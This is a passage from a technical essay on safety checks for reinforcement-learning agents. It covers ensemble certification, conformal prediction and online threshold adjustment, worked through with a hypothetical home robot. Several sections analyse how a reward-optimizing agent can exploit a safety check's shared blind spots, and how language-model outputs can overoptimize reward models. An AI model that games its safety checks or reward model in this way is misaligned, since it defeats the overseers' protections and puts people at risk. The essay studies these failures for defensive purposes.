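*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents the method closest to the rule of clearing an action only if every ensemble member approves. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a planner looks for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close to the proposal as possible. Each of five networks predicts a region for the robot's state after every action in the sequence. The planner certifies the sequence only if all five networks' predicted regions stay within the safety limits and end in an area where a simple backup controller can keep the robot safe. If it finds no such sequence, the robot continues with the last certified plan.

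The safety argument assumes that the real state always falls inside at least one network's region or between the regions. This resembles the assumption in the theorem on sampled functions that one of them is close to the true function. Gronauer and colleagues call their assumption very strong, because a network is accurate only where it has data.

Experiments tested the ensemble method on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, with five seeds per task. Before training, a backup controller collected 8,000 samples, less than three minutes of experience at 50 measurements per second. The method had significantly fewer safety violations than the other learning methods overall, although one of them did about as well on the drone. Violations still occurred in every task.

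Gronauer and colleagues then added a rough physical model, whose parameters were wrong by 20%, to each network. This reduced violations by about a factor of ten. They fell to zero for the pendulum and nearly to zero for the drone. Even an inaccurate physical model describes how the system behaves where the networks have no data, which more networks trained on the same data cannot do.

The planner sometimes failed to find a sequence that satisfied all five networks, in at most 2% of steps in most tasks but in about 39% of steps in the worst case for the arm. After too many failures in a row, the method turned the safety limits into penalties so that the robot could continue, and the safety argument no longer applies from that point. SABRE's agent would use its fallback policy instead.

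In the pendulum task, Gronauer and colleagues also compared 54 combinations of settings, each with five trials. Larger ensembles had fewer violations on average. They also made the agent more cautious, since a single inaccurate network can block a safe action. Finding a plan takes more computation as the number and size of the networks grow, so the experiments used networks with at most 20 units in each hidden layer, which are much smaller than modern networks that process camera images.

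### Earlier tests on single actions

SABRE's check judges an action in a given state, whereas most of the experiments above judge whole policies or planned sequences. Some older work is closer to SABRE in this respect. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained networks to predict from a camera image whether a short sequence of commands would end in a collision. To make the networks differ, they combined bootstrapping with dropout, which randomly switches off units. If f is a network's output before its conversion to a probability, the cautious estimate of the collision risk is

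L(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ)

Kahn and colleagues measured the spread before converting the outputs to probabilities with L, because L flattens large differences. Suppose two networks output −8 and −2, which correspond to collision probabilities of 0.03% and 12%. The mean output is −5 and the standard deviation is 3, so with λ = 2 the estimated risk is L(1), or 73%. Adding two standard deviations to the mean of the probabilities instead gives only 18%. The same disagreement can therefore block an action when measured on one scale but not on the other.

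The robots moved slowly where the estimated risk was high and faster where it was low. In tests on a simulated quadrotor, a real quadrotor and a real toy car, this approach had substantially fewer dangerous collisions during training than methods that ignored uncertainty. But the robots still had to collide at low speed to learn, which SABRE's rule would not allow. SOOPER's penalty is a later version of the same idea, with a fallback policy added.

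Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested ensembles in environments the agent had not seen during training. The first was a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. Even after training on 1,000 grids, an ordinary agent still walked into lava in new ones. Averaging the action values of nine independently trained networks reduced these accidents significantly. So did a single separate classifier that blocked moves it predicted to be catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, however, the classifier also stopped the agent from reaching some goals.

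The second setting was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on between 10 and 200 levels and combined their decisions by averaging or majority vote. Neither rule significantly reduced falls into lava on new levels. The researchers suggest that the delay between action and accident explains the difference from the grid results. In the grid, lava is one step away, but in CoinRun an agent commits to a jump several steps before it lands in the lava.

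Neither averaging nor voting requires unanimity, so these results are weak evidence about a check that requires all members to agree. If an ensemble in the hallway has thresholds of 4, 5 and 7 and the robot proposes a speed of 4.5, two of the three members classify it as safe, which is enough to pass a majority vote but not a unanimous check.

Kenton and colleagues also examined whether the five agents' disagreement could be used to warn a human supervisor. They predicted accidents on 1,000 new levels from the mean and the spread of the agents' estimates of future reward. For agents trained on ten levels, including the spread made predictions one step ahead more accurate. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, which would still leave a supervisor time to react. It also helped less for agents trained on more levels.

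### Why the members make the same mistakes

Ensembles miss some hazards because their members can all learn the same flawed rule. Suppose every cable that the vacuum's owner has labelled is black and lies on a pale floor. Five networks can all learn to treat dark lines as dangerous. All five would then classify driving forward as safe when the vacuum meets a white cable. Different starting weights do not prevent this, and neither does bootstrapping, which Kahn and colleagues expect to produce disagreement in unfamiliar surroundings.

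The members usually also share an architecture, so they tend to extrapolate beyond the data in similar ways. Pretraining can add another shared weakness. In one of SOOPER's tests, the agent controlled the cart from camera images that a single pretrained network had turned into features. SOOPER stayed within its limit in this task but, as with linear checks on learned features, no member can detect a hazard that the shared features leave out.

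The effect of shared mistakes on an interval is easy to calculate. Suppose each member's prediction error has variance v, and a share ρ of that variance comes from an error that all members have in common. The members' spread reflects only the rest:

expected variance among the members = (1 − ρ) · v

With ρ = 0.9, the members' standard deviation is about 32% of the true typical error. In a very large ensemble, the individual errors average out but the shared error remains. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value then lies within two member standard deviations of the ensemble mean only about half the time. Adding members makes the estimate of this spread more precise but doesn't increase the spread.

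Ensemble checks are riskier in new surroundings because the members' shared error can rise without their disagreement rising. Labels correct the mistakes that members share on familiar floors, but no labels have yet corrected the ones they share in a new house. SOOPER's tests under changed dynamics are encouraging, but Wendl and colleagues anticipated the kinds of change and trained the fallback policy for them, so a kind of hazard that nobody anticipated would be a harder test.

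### Choosing among cleared actions

Even a low error rate can be too high when the agent chooses among many actions. If each of n unsafe actions independently has a probability p of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. To reduce it to 5%, the designer would need an error rate of about 0.05% per action.

Additional members reduce the rate quickly if their mistakes are independent. If each member wrongly approves 10% of unsafe actions, five independent members all approve the same unsafe action with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Now suppose that 1% of unsafe actions involve a hazard that no member can detect, like the white cable, and that the members' other mistakes are independent. The next table shows the chance that at least one of 100 unsafe actions passes.

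| Members | All mistakes independent | 1% of hazards invisible to every member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 63% | 87% |
| 3 | 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30 | almost 0 | 63% |

Adding members beyond five improves the values in the last column by almost nothing. The calculation treats the 100 actions as independent. If they all involve the same hazard, the chance that any of them passes may be close to 1%, but if one passes, they all do.

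Optimizing for reward can also lead the agent to the check's rare mistakes. Suppose the check clears 10,000 actions, and the only unsafe one is a time-saving shortcut across a cable. An action picked at random from those cleared would be unsafe only 0.01% of the time. But an agent that optimizes reward may learn to take the shortcut on every trip, because it passes the check and earns the most reward.

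A suitable test is to have an agent look for the check's mistakes. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes such a test with a single learned blocker in the video game Pong, where entering a certain zone of the screen counted as a catastrophe. The blocker learned from a human's decisions about one agent, then stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one previously trained with rewards for entering that zone. This is stronger evidence than a test on random actions, but Pong has simple images and only one kind of catastrophe, so the blocker had little chance of encountering an unfamiliar danger.

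Ensembles of reward models provide evidence from a more complicated setting. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. A system that generates many answers and selects the highest-scoring one may select an answer that the reward model overrates. This is the same problem as selecting an action wrongly cleared as safe, although the harm is usually a bad answer rather than an accident.

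Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways of using ensembles of reward models to reduce overoptimization. One uses the lowest score that any member gives, as the ensemble safety check does, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement. They measured the quality of the answers with a larger reward model in place of human judgment. When the system chose the best of many answers, both methods almost eliminated the harm from overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. When they trained the language model itself, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

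Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* They compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the random seed of their final training with ensembles whose members also had different pretraining seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ones did best. But neither kind eliminated the exploitation of errors, because in some cases all the members overrated the same kinds of answers. Separate pretraining reduces these shared mistakes but takes considerably more computation, and members that learn from the same preference data can still have the same flaws.

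In both studies, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement worked better than relying on one model. For a safety check, the remaining failures matter more than the average improvement, because one wrong answer shared by many of the models can be enough to defeat the check.

Gronauer and colleagues also limit this kind of exploitation. They require each planned sequence to end in an area supported by earlier data, and they deliberately use an outdated, smaller version of that area. A longer delay in updating it led to fewer violations but also less reward. The delay gives the agent fewer unfamiliar places in which to exploit the networks' shared mistakes, though it doesn't correct them.

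### How much can a run without violations prove?

If none of n independent runs has a violation, the true violation rate may still be above zero. The highest rate consistent with such a result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. Applied to some of the experiments above, this gives:

| Experiment | Runs | Highest violation rate per run still plausible |
|---|---|---|
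| Vignola and colleagues, race car | 3 | 63% |
| Vignola and colleagues, thirty sampled models, each task | 5 | 45% |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car | 5 | 45% |
| Vignola and colleagues, five networks, each simulated task | 25 | 11% |

A violation here means that the measured cost exceeded the budget. The true rates may well be far lower, but three or five runs are too few to show this. Even the 11% figure is optimistic, because the 25 runs share five starting models and one set of recorded data. Ruling out a violation rate above 1% per run would take 299 independent runs without a violation.

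We count runs rather than episodes because episodes in the same run are not independent, since each run keeps using networks trained on its own earlier data. If the 3 × 75 = 225 episodes that the race car completed were independent, the limit would fall to 1.3% per episode.

SABRE's standard is much harder to test. Confirming an error rate of one in 700,000 by testing alone would take about 2.1 million independent decisions without an error. The decisions would also have to resemble the trained agent's, since random actions would rarely include the shortcut across the cable.

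Running more seeds doesn't show how the check would perform in new surroundings, because different seeds change how the networks learn but usually leave the task and its hazards the same. If an agent completes 1,000 successful runs in a simulated house without stairs, we learn a lot about that house but almost nothing about how the check would classify a move at the top of a staircase.

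## Can labelled test data restore a guarantee?

An ensemble's range or a hand-set interval has no proven error rate, but a designer can measure how it performs on labelled cases held out from training. Split conformal prediction turns such measurements into a guarantee. It works with any safety score, such as an ensemble's lowest predicted value, and does not require realizability or a norm bound. But its guarantee is much weaker than SABRE's.

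### Setting the threshold with held-out cases

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used the method to build alarms for drivers and for robots that grasp objects. Adapted to a safety check, it has four steps:

1. The designer trains a model on some of the labels. The model gives each state-action pair a score, and higher scores mean safer.
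2. From the remaining labels, the designer takes the unsafe pairs and computes their scores.
3. The designer sets a threshold that only a few of these scores exceed.
4. The check clears a new action only if its score is above the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 held-out unsafe pairs, and the designer uses the fifth-highest of their scores as the threshold. If a new unsafe pair comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The check clears the pair only if its score ranks in the top five, so the chance of a wrong clearance is 5%. Using the highest score as the threshold would reduce this to 1%. With m unsafe pairs, the method cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(m + 1) unless it clears nothing, so a rate of one in 700,000 would require 699,999 unsafe pairs.

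The argument requires only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It doesn't matter how the model works or how good it is. A poor score makes the check overcautious, but the 5% guarantee still holds.

Too few examples have the same effect. Luo and colleagues consider an alarm that depends only on how scores rank and may miss at most a share ε of dangers. They prove that, with m unsafe examples, it must go off in at least 1 − (m + 1)ε of safe situations. With nine unsafe examples and a target of 1%, it must go off in at least 90% of safe situations. In tests on recorded driving data, they typically used about 50 unsafe examples. The share of missed dangers stayed below its theoretical limit, and false alarms were rare.

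### What the 5% refers to

The guarantee limits the share of unsafe actions that the check clears, which can be quite different from the share of cleared actions that are unsafe. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 actions, of which 200 are unsafe. With a 5% limit, the check clears at most 10 of the unsafe actions on average. If it clears 10 unsafe actions and 400 safe ones, about 2.4% of the cleared actions are unsafe. If its score is poor and it clears the same 10 but only 40 safe ones, the figure is 20%.

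The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets the designer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and every later decision uses that threshold. With 99 independent cases, about one set in twenty gives a threshold that lets through more than 9% of unsafe actions. Luo and colleagues note that errors can therefore cluster. This matters little to a driver who rarely faces more than one dangerous situation, but more to a company with a large fleet.

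Finally, the 5% is an average over situations. Suppose three of the 99 unsafe pairs are moves at the top of the stairs, and the model gives them the three highest scores. All three are above the threshold, so the check would clear moves like these every time. The overall rate can still be 5%, because they make up only about 3% of unsafe cases.

An owner would prefer a check that errs at most 5% of the time in each situation. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that without further assumptions no useful method can promise this when inputs are continuous, as camera images practically are. For any safe action, we can imagine a second world that differs only in that this action is unsafe in this exact state. The labelled data will almost never include that state, much as the two measurements missed the cable between them, so the check treats the action the same way in both worlds. The guarantee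 lets it clear the action at most 5% of the time in the second world, so the same limit applies in the first. A check with this guarantee would therefore reject every safe action at least 95% of the time.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) look for guarantees between these extremes. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

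One compromise is to set a separate threshold for each of a few groups, such as staircases, kitchens and bedrooms. The 5% limit then holds within each group, but each group needs at least 19 unsafe examples. The check can still miss a hazard every time if nobody thought to create a group for it.

### How many clean trials does a given error rate require?

To learn the error rate of one finished check, rather than an average over possible held-out sets, a designer must stop changing the check and test it on new cases. If n independent trials contain no error, the earlier limit of about 3/n applies, but here each trial can be a single cleared action instead of a whole run. SABRE's owner can judge actions that the robot hasn't taken, so an error found in this test harms nobody.

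| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Owner's time for 95%, at five seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 42 hours |
| 1 in 700,000 | 2.1 million | 3.2 million | 2,900 hours |

Luo and colleagues point out that an alarm that catches all 30 dangers in a test has not been proven to miss fewer than 5% of dangers. Its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Their method can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with about 30 examples only because the guarantee holds on average.

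If the owner finds one mistake in 299 trials, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. A designer who then repairs the check must test it on new cases, because the old ones influenced the repair. Testing several checks and keeping one that passes also requires more data. With ten candidates, each needs about 530 error-free trials instead of 299 to rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence overall.

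### When some errors are worse than others

Conformal risk control extends the method from counting errors to any loss with a known upper limit B. For example, a scratched chair leg might have a loss of 0.1 and a fall down the stairs a loss of 1. An action that the check does not clear has a loss of zero. If R(λ) is the average loss on n held-out cases when the threshold is λ, the designer chooses the lowest λ for which

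n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the resulting theorem that the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is at most α. With 999 held-out cases, B = 1 and α = 1%, the total loss on those cases can be at most 9, equivalent to 90 scratches or nine falls.

The theorem requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case. This excludes some natural measures, such as the share of cleared actions that are unsafe. If each case is a room, a lenient threshold might clear 100 actions in one room, two of them unsafe, and a stricter one might clear ten, one of them unsafe. The loss then rises from 2% to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when a loss can rise this way, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever target the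 designer chose.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a simple repair that replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This is valid but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, meaning that no single held-out case changes the chosen threshold much.

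*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses stability. Its method starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the risk estimate exceeds the target. The paper tests the method on a language model's answers to medical questions, where the loss is the share of retained claims that are false. The average loss stayed at or below every target tested.

### How the agent changes its own test

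An agent that acts on the check soon breaks exchangeability. The designer may have collected the held-out cases while the robot drove slowly, but a policy trained for reward proposes fast moves, which also take the robot to new places. If the new policy often drives to the stairs, moves there might rise from 3% to 50% of unsafe proposals. The check in the example above clears all of these moves, so its error rate would rise from 5% to at least 50%, even though the score and threshold are unchanged. Choosing the most rewarding cleared action also favors the check's mistakes.

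If the designer knows how the mix of cases has changed, they can correct for the change by weighting the held-out cases. Suppose 80% of these cases come from the living room and 20% from the kitchen, but the robot will now divide its time equally between the two rooms. Each living-room case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each kitchen case gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The designer then sets the threshold using the weighted cases. This correction requires held-out cases from every room where the robot will work.

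Prinster and colleagues observe that the agent itself causes much of the change, and that it knows exactly how likely each of its policies is to choose each action. They start with a safe policy, meaning one whose expected loss is at most α, and a new policy trained for reward. The agent runs a mixture of the two that limits how far any action's probability can rise:

π(a | s) is proportional to min( π_new(a | s), r · π_safe(a | s) )

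Suppose that at a doorway the safe policy waits 90% of the time, drives slowly 9% of the time and drives fast 1% of the time. The new policy's probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. With r = 2, the formula gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02, which become 33%, 60% and 7% when scaled to add up to one. The robot drives slowly much more often than under the safe policy, but it rarely drives fast.

To choose r, the method starts near zero, where the mixture equals the safe policy, and increases r as long as

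w_max · B + Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ ≤ α

Here ℓᵢ is the loss recorded in case i. The weight wᵢ reflects how much more likely that case is under the mixture than under the policies that produced the data, and w_max is the largest weight the next case could have. All the weights together add up to one. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · u

where u is the expected relative change in r if one case in the data is replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and u = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The proof needs exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

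In a task where a learner chose its own training data, the violation rate stayed at or below the 20% target on three datasets. In a simulated problem modelled on protein design, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible without the method, but with it the designers could control that share by setting α. In an optimization task with a target of 40%, the method stayed well below the target, while a standard baseline exceeded it. A robot near a staircase would need a far lower target than any of these.

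SABRE's setting would create other problems for the method. The safe policy must have some chance of taking every action that the mixture might take, so a fallback policy that always stays put provides no data about driving. The theorem also assumes that situations come from a fixed distribution, whereas a robot's moves determine which states it meets next. A designer could treat a whole episode as one action, but the probability ratios then multiply from step to step. With r = 2 for an episode of 20 steps, the mixture could make each chosen action only about 3.5% more likely, on average, than the safe policy does.

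### Adjusting the threshold after each violation

Online conformal methods do not need exchangeable data. They observe the loss after every decision and adjust how cautious the agent is. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use the update

λ ← λ + τ(ε − loss)

where a higher λ means bolder decisions, τ is the step size and ε is the target for the average loss. If some setting λ_safe keeps the average loss over K steps at or below ε, and λ does not start too far below it, then after t ≥ K steps

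average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/τ + K)/t

This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses.

In the hallway, let λ be the robot's speed, with τ = 1 and ε = 5%. Each safe move raises the speed by 0.05, and each unsafe move lowers it by 0.95. If the robot starts at speed 3 and the true threshold is 5, its first 41 moves are safe. The next one, at 5.05, is unsafe, and the speed falls to 4.10. From then on, every twentieth move is unsafe. The robot meets its 5% target, but it keeps exceeding the threshold because each safe move raises its speed.

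In a simulated factory, Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to set the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picked up items. The average share of failed grasps never exceeded the target of 5% in 1,000 runs. They also simulated a robot crossing a busy area with recorded pedestrian movements. The target was an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. With a step size of 50, the robot met this target, averaging 3.3 meters, but still collided with someone. With step sizes of 100 or more, it had no collisions.

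Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to SafeOpt, whose guarantee depends on a norm bound that designers rarely know. They adjust the interval's multiplier β after each test instead of calculating it in advance. The algorithm keeps a running score E of excess violations:

E ← E + τ(v − α′)
β = F⁻¹((1 + E)/2), with E limited to values between 0 and 1 in this line

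Here v is 1 if the last setting was unsafe and 0 otherwise, F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and α′ is slightly stricter than the permitted violation rate α. When E reaches 1, β is infinite, and the algorithm may test only settings known to be safe at the start.

For example, with 50 tests, α = 30%, τ = 2 and E starting at 0, α′ is about 0.28. At first β is 0, so the algorithm relies entirely on the Gaussian process's mean prediction. If the first test is unsafe, E rises to 1.45, and the next test must use a setting known to be safe. After that test, E is 0.90 and β is about 1.6, so the algorithm can explore again. After another safe test, β falls to about 0.45.

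Zhang and colleagues prove that if the safety measurements have no noise, the share of unsafe tests is at most α with certainty, whatever the safety function is. With noisy measurements, the same limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided a measurement counts as safe only if it exceeds zero by a margin. For 25 tests with normally distributed noise and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations.

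One experiment compared the new method with SafeOpt on a synthetic function, using a wrong kernel for both. The new method stayed within its 30% limit throughout. SafeOpt had a target of zero but exceeded 30% for much of the early part of the run. The new method also found a slightly better setting, at 97.5% of the best possible value compared with SafeOpt's 94.5%. In a test with film recommendations, where a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe, the new method met every target. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound, recommended some unsafe films.

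Sometimes nobody can observe whether a decision was a violation. In a trial of a new blood pressure drug, for instance, a treatment may count as unsafe if the patient would have done better with standard care, but each patient receives only one of the two. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, use split conformal prediction on earlier patients to set an upper limit on the missing outcome. They then apply Zhang and colleagues' update, with a stricter target to allow for limits that turn out to be wrong. If the earlier patients were younger, they use weights to adjust for the difference in age. The method met its targets in tests on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings. In their clinical example, the permitted violation rate is 1%, or ten patients in a trial of 1,000.

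### Which violations can an agent afford?

Online methods detect that their settings are too risky only when a violation occurs, and they need to permit at least one violation per run. With 50 tests and a target of 1%, fewer than one violation is permitted, so Zhang and colleagues' method could guarantee the target only by keeping to the initial safe settings.

A guarantee on the long-run average is acceptable when errors do little harm and the system can continue afterwards. A bad film recommendation wastes someone's evening, and a failed grasp delays a factory by a few seconds. But a robot that falls down the stairs may never make the thousands of safe moves needed to bring its average back to the target. The guarantee also counts all violations equally unless the designer assigns them different losses. Even then, the method can allow a dangerous move after a long series of harmless ones.

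These methods also need to know the result of every decision before the next one, whereas SABRE's owner answers a few hundred questions between episodes. The owner can judge actions the robot hasn't taken, which offers a partial way around both problems. The robot could propose a move, carry out the fallback policy's action instead, and adjust its threshold once the owner has judged the proposal. The proposed moves would then cause no real violations, but they would make no real progress either. If the robot starts carrying out its proposals before the owner has judged them, any violations will be real.
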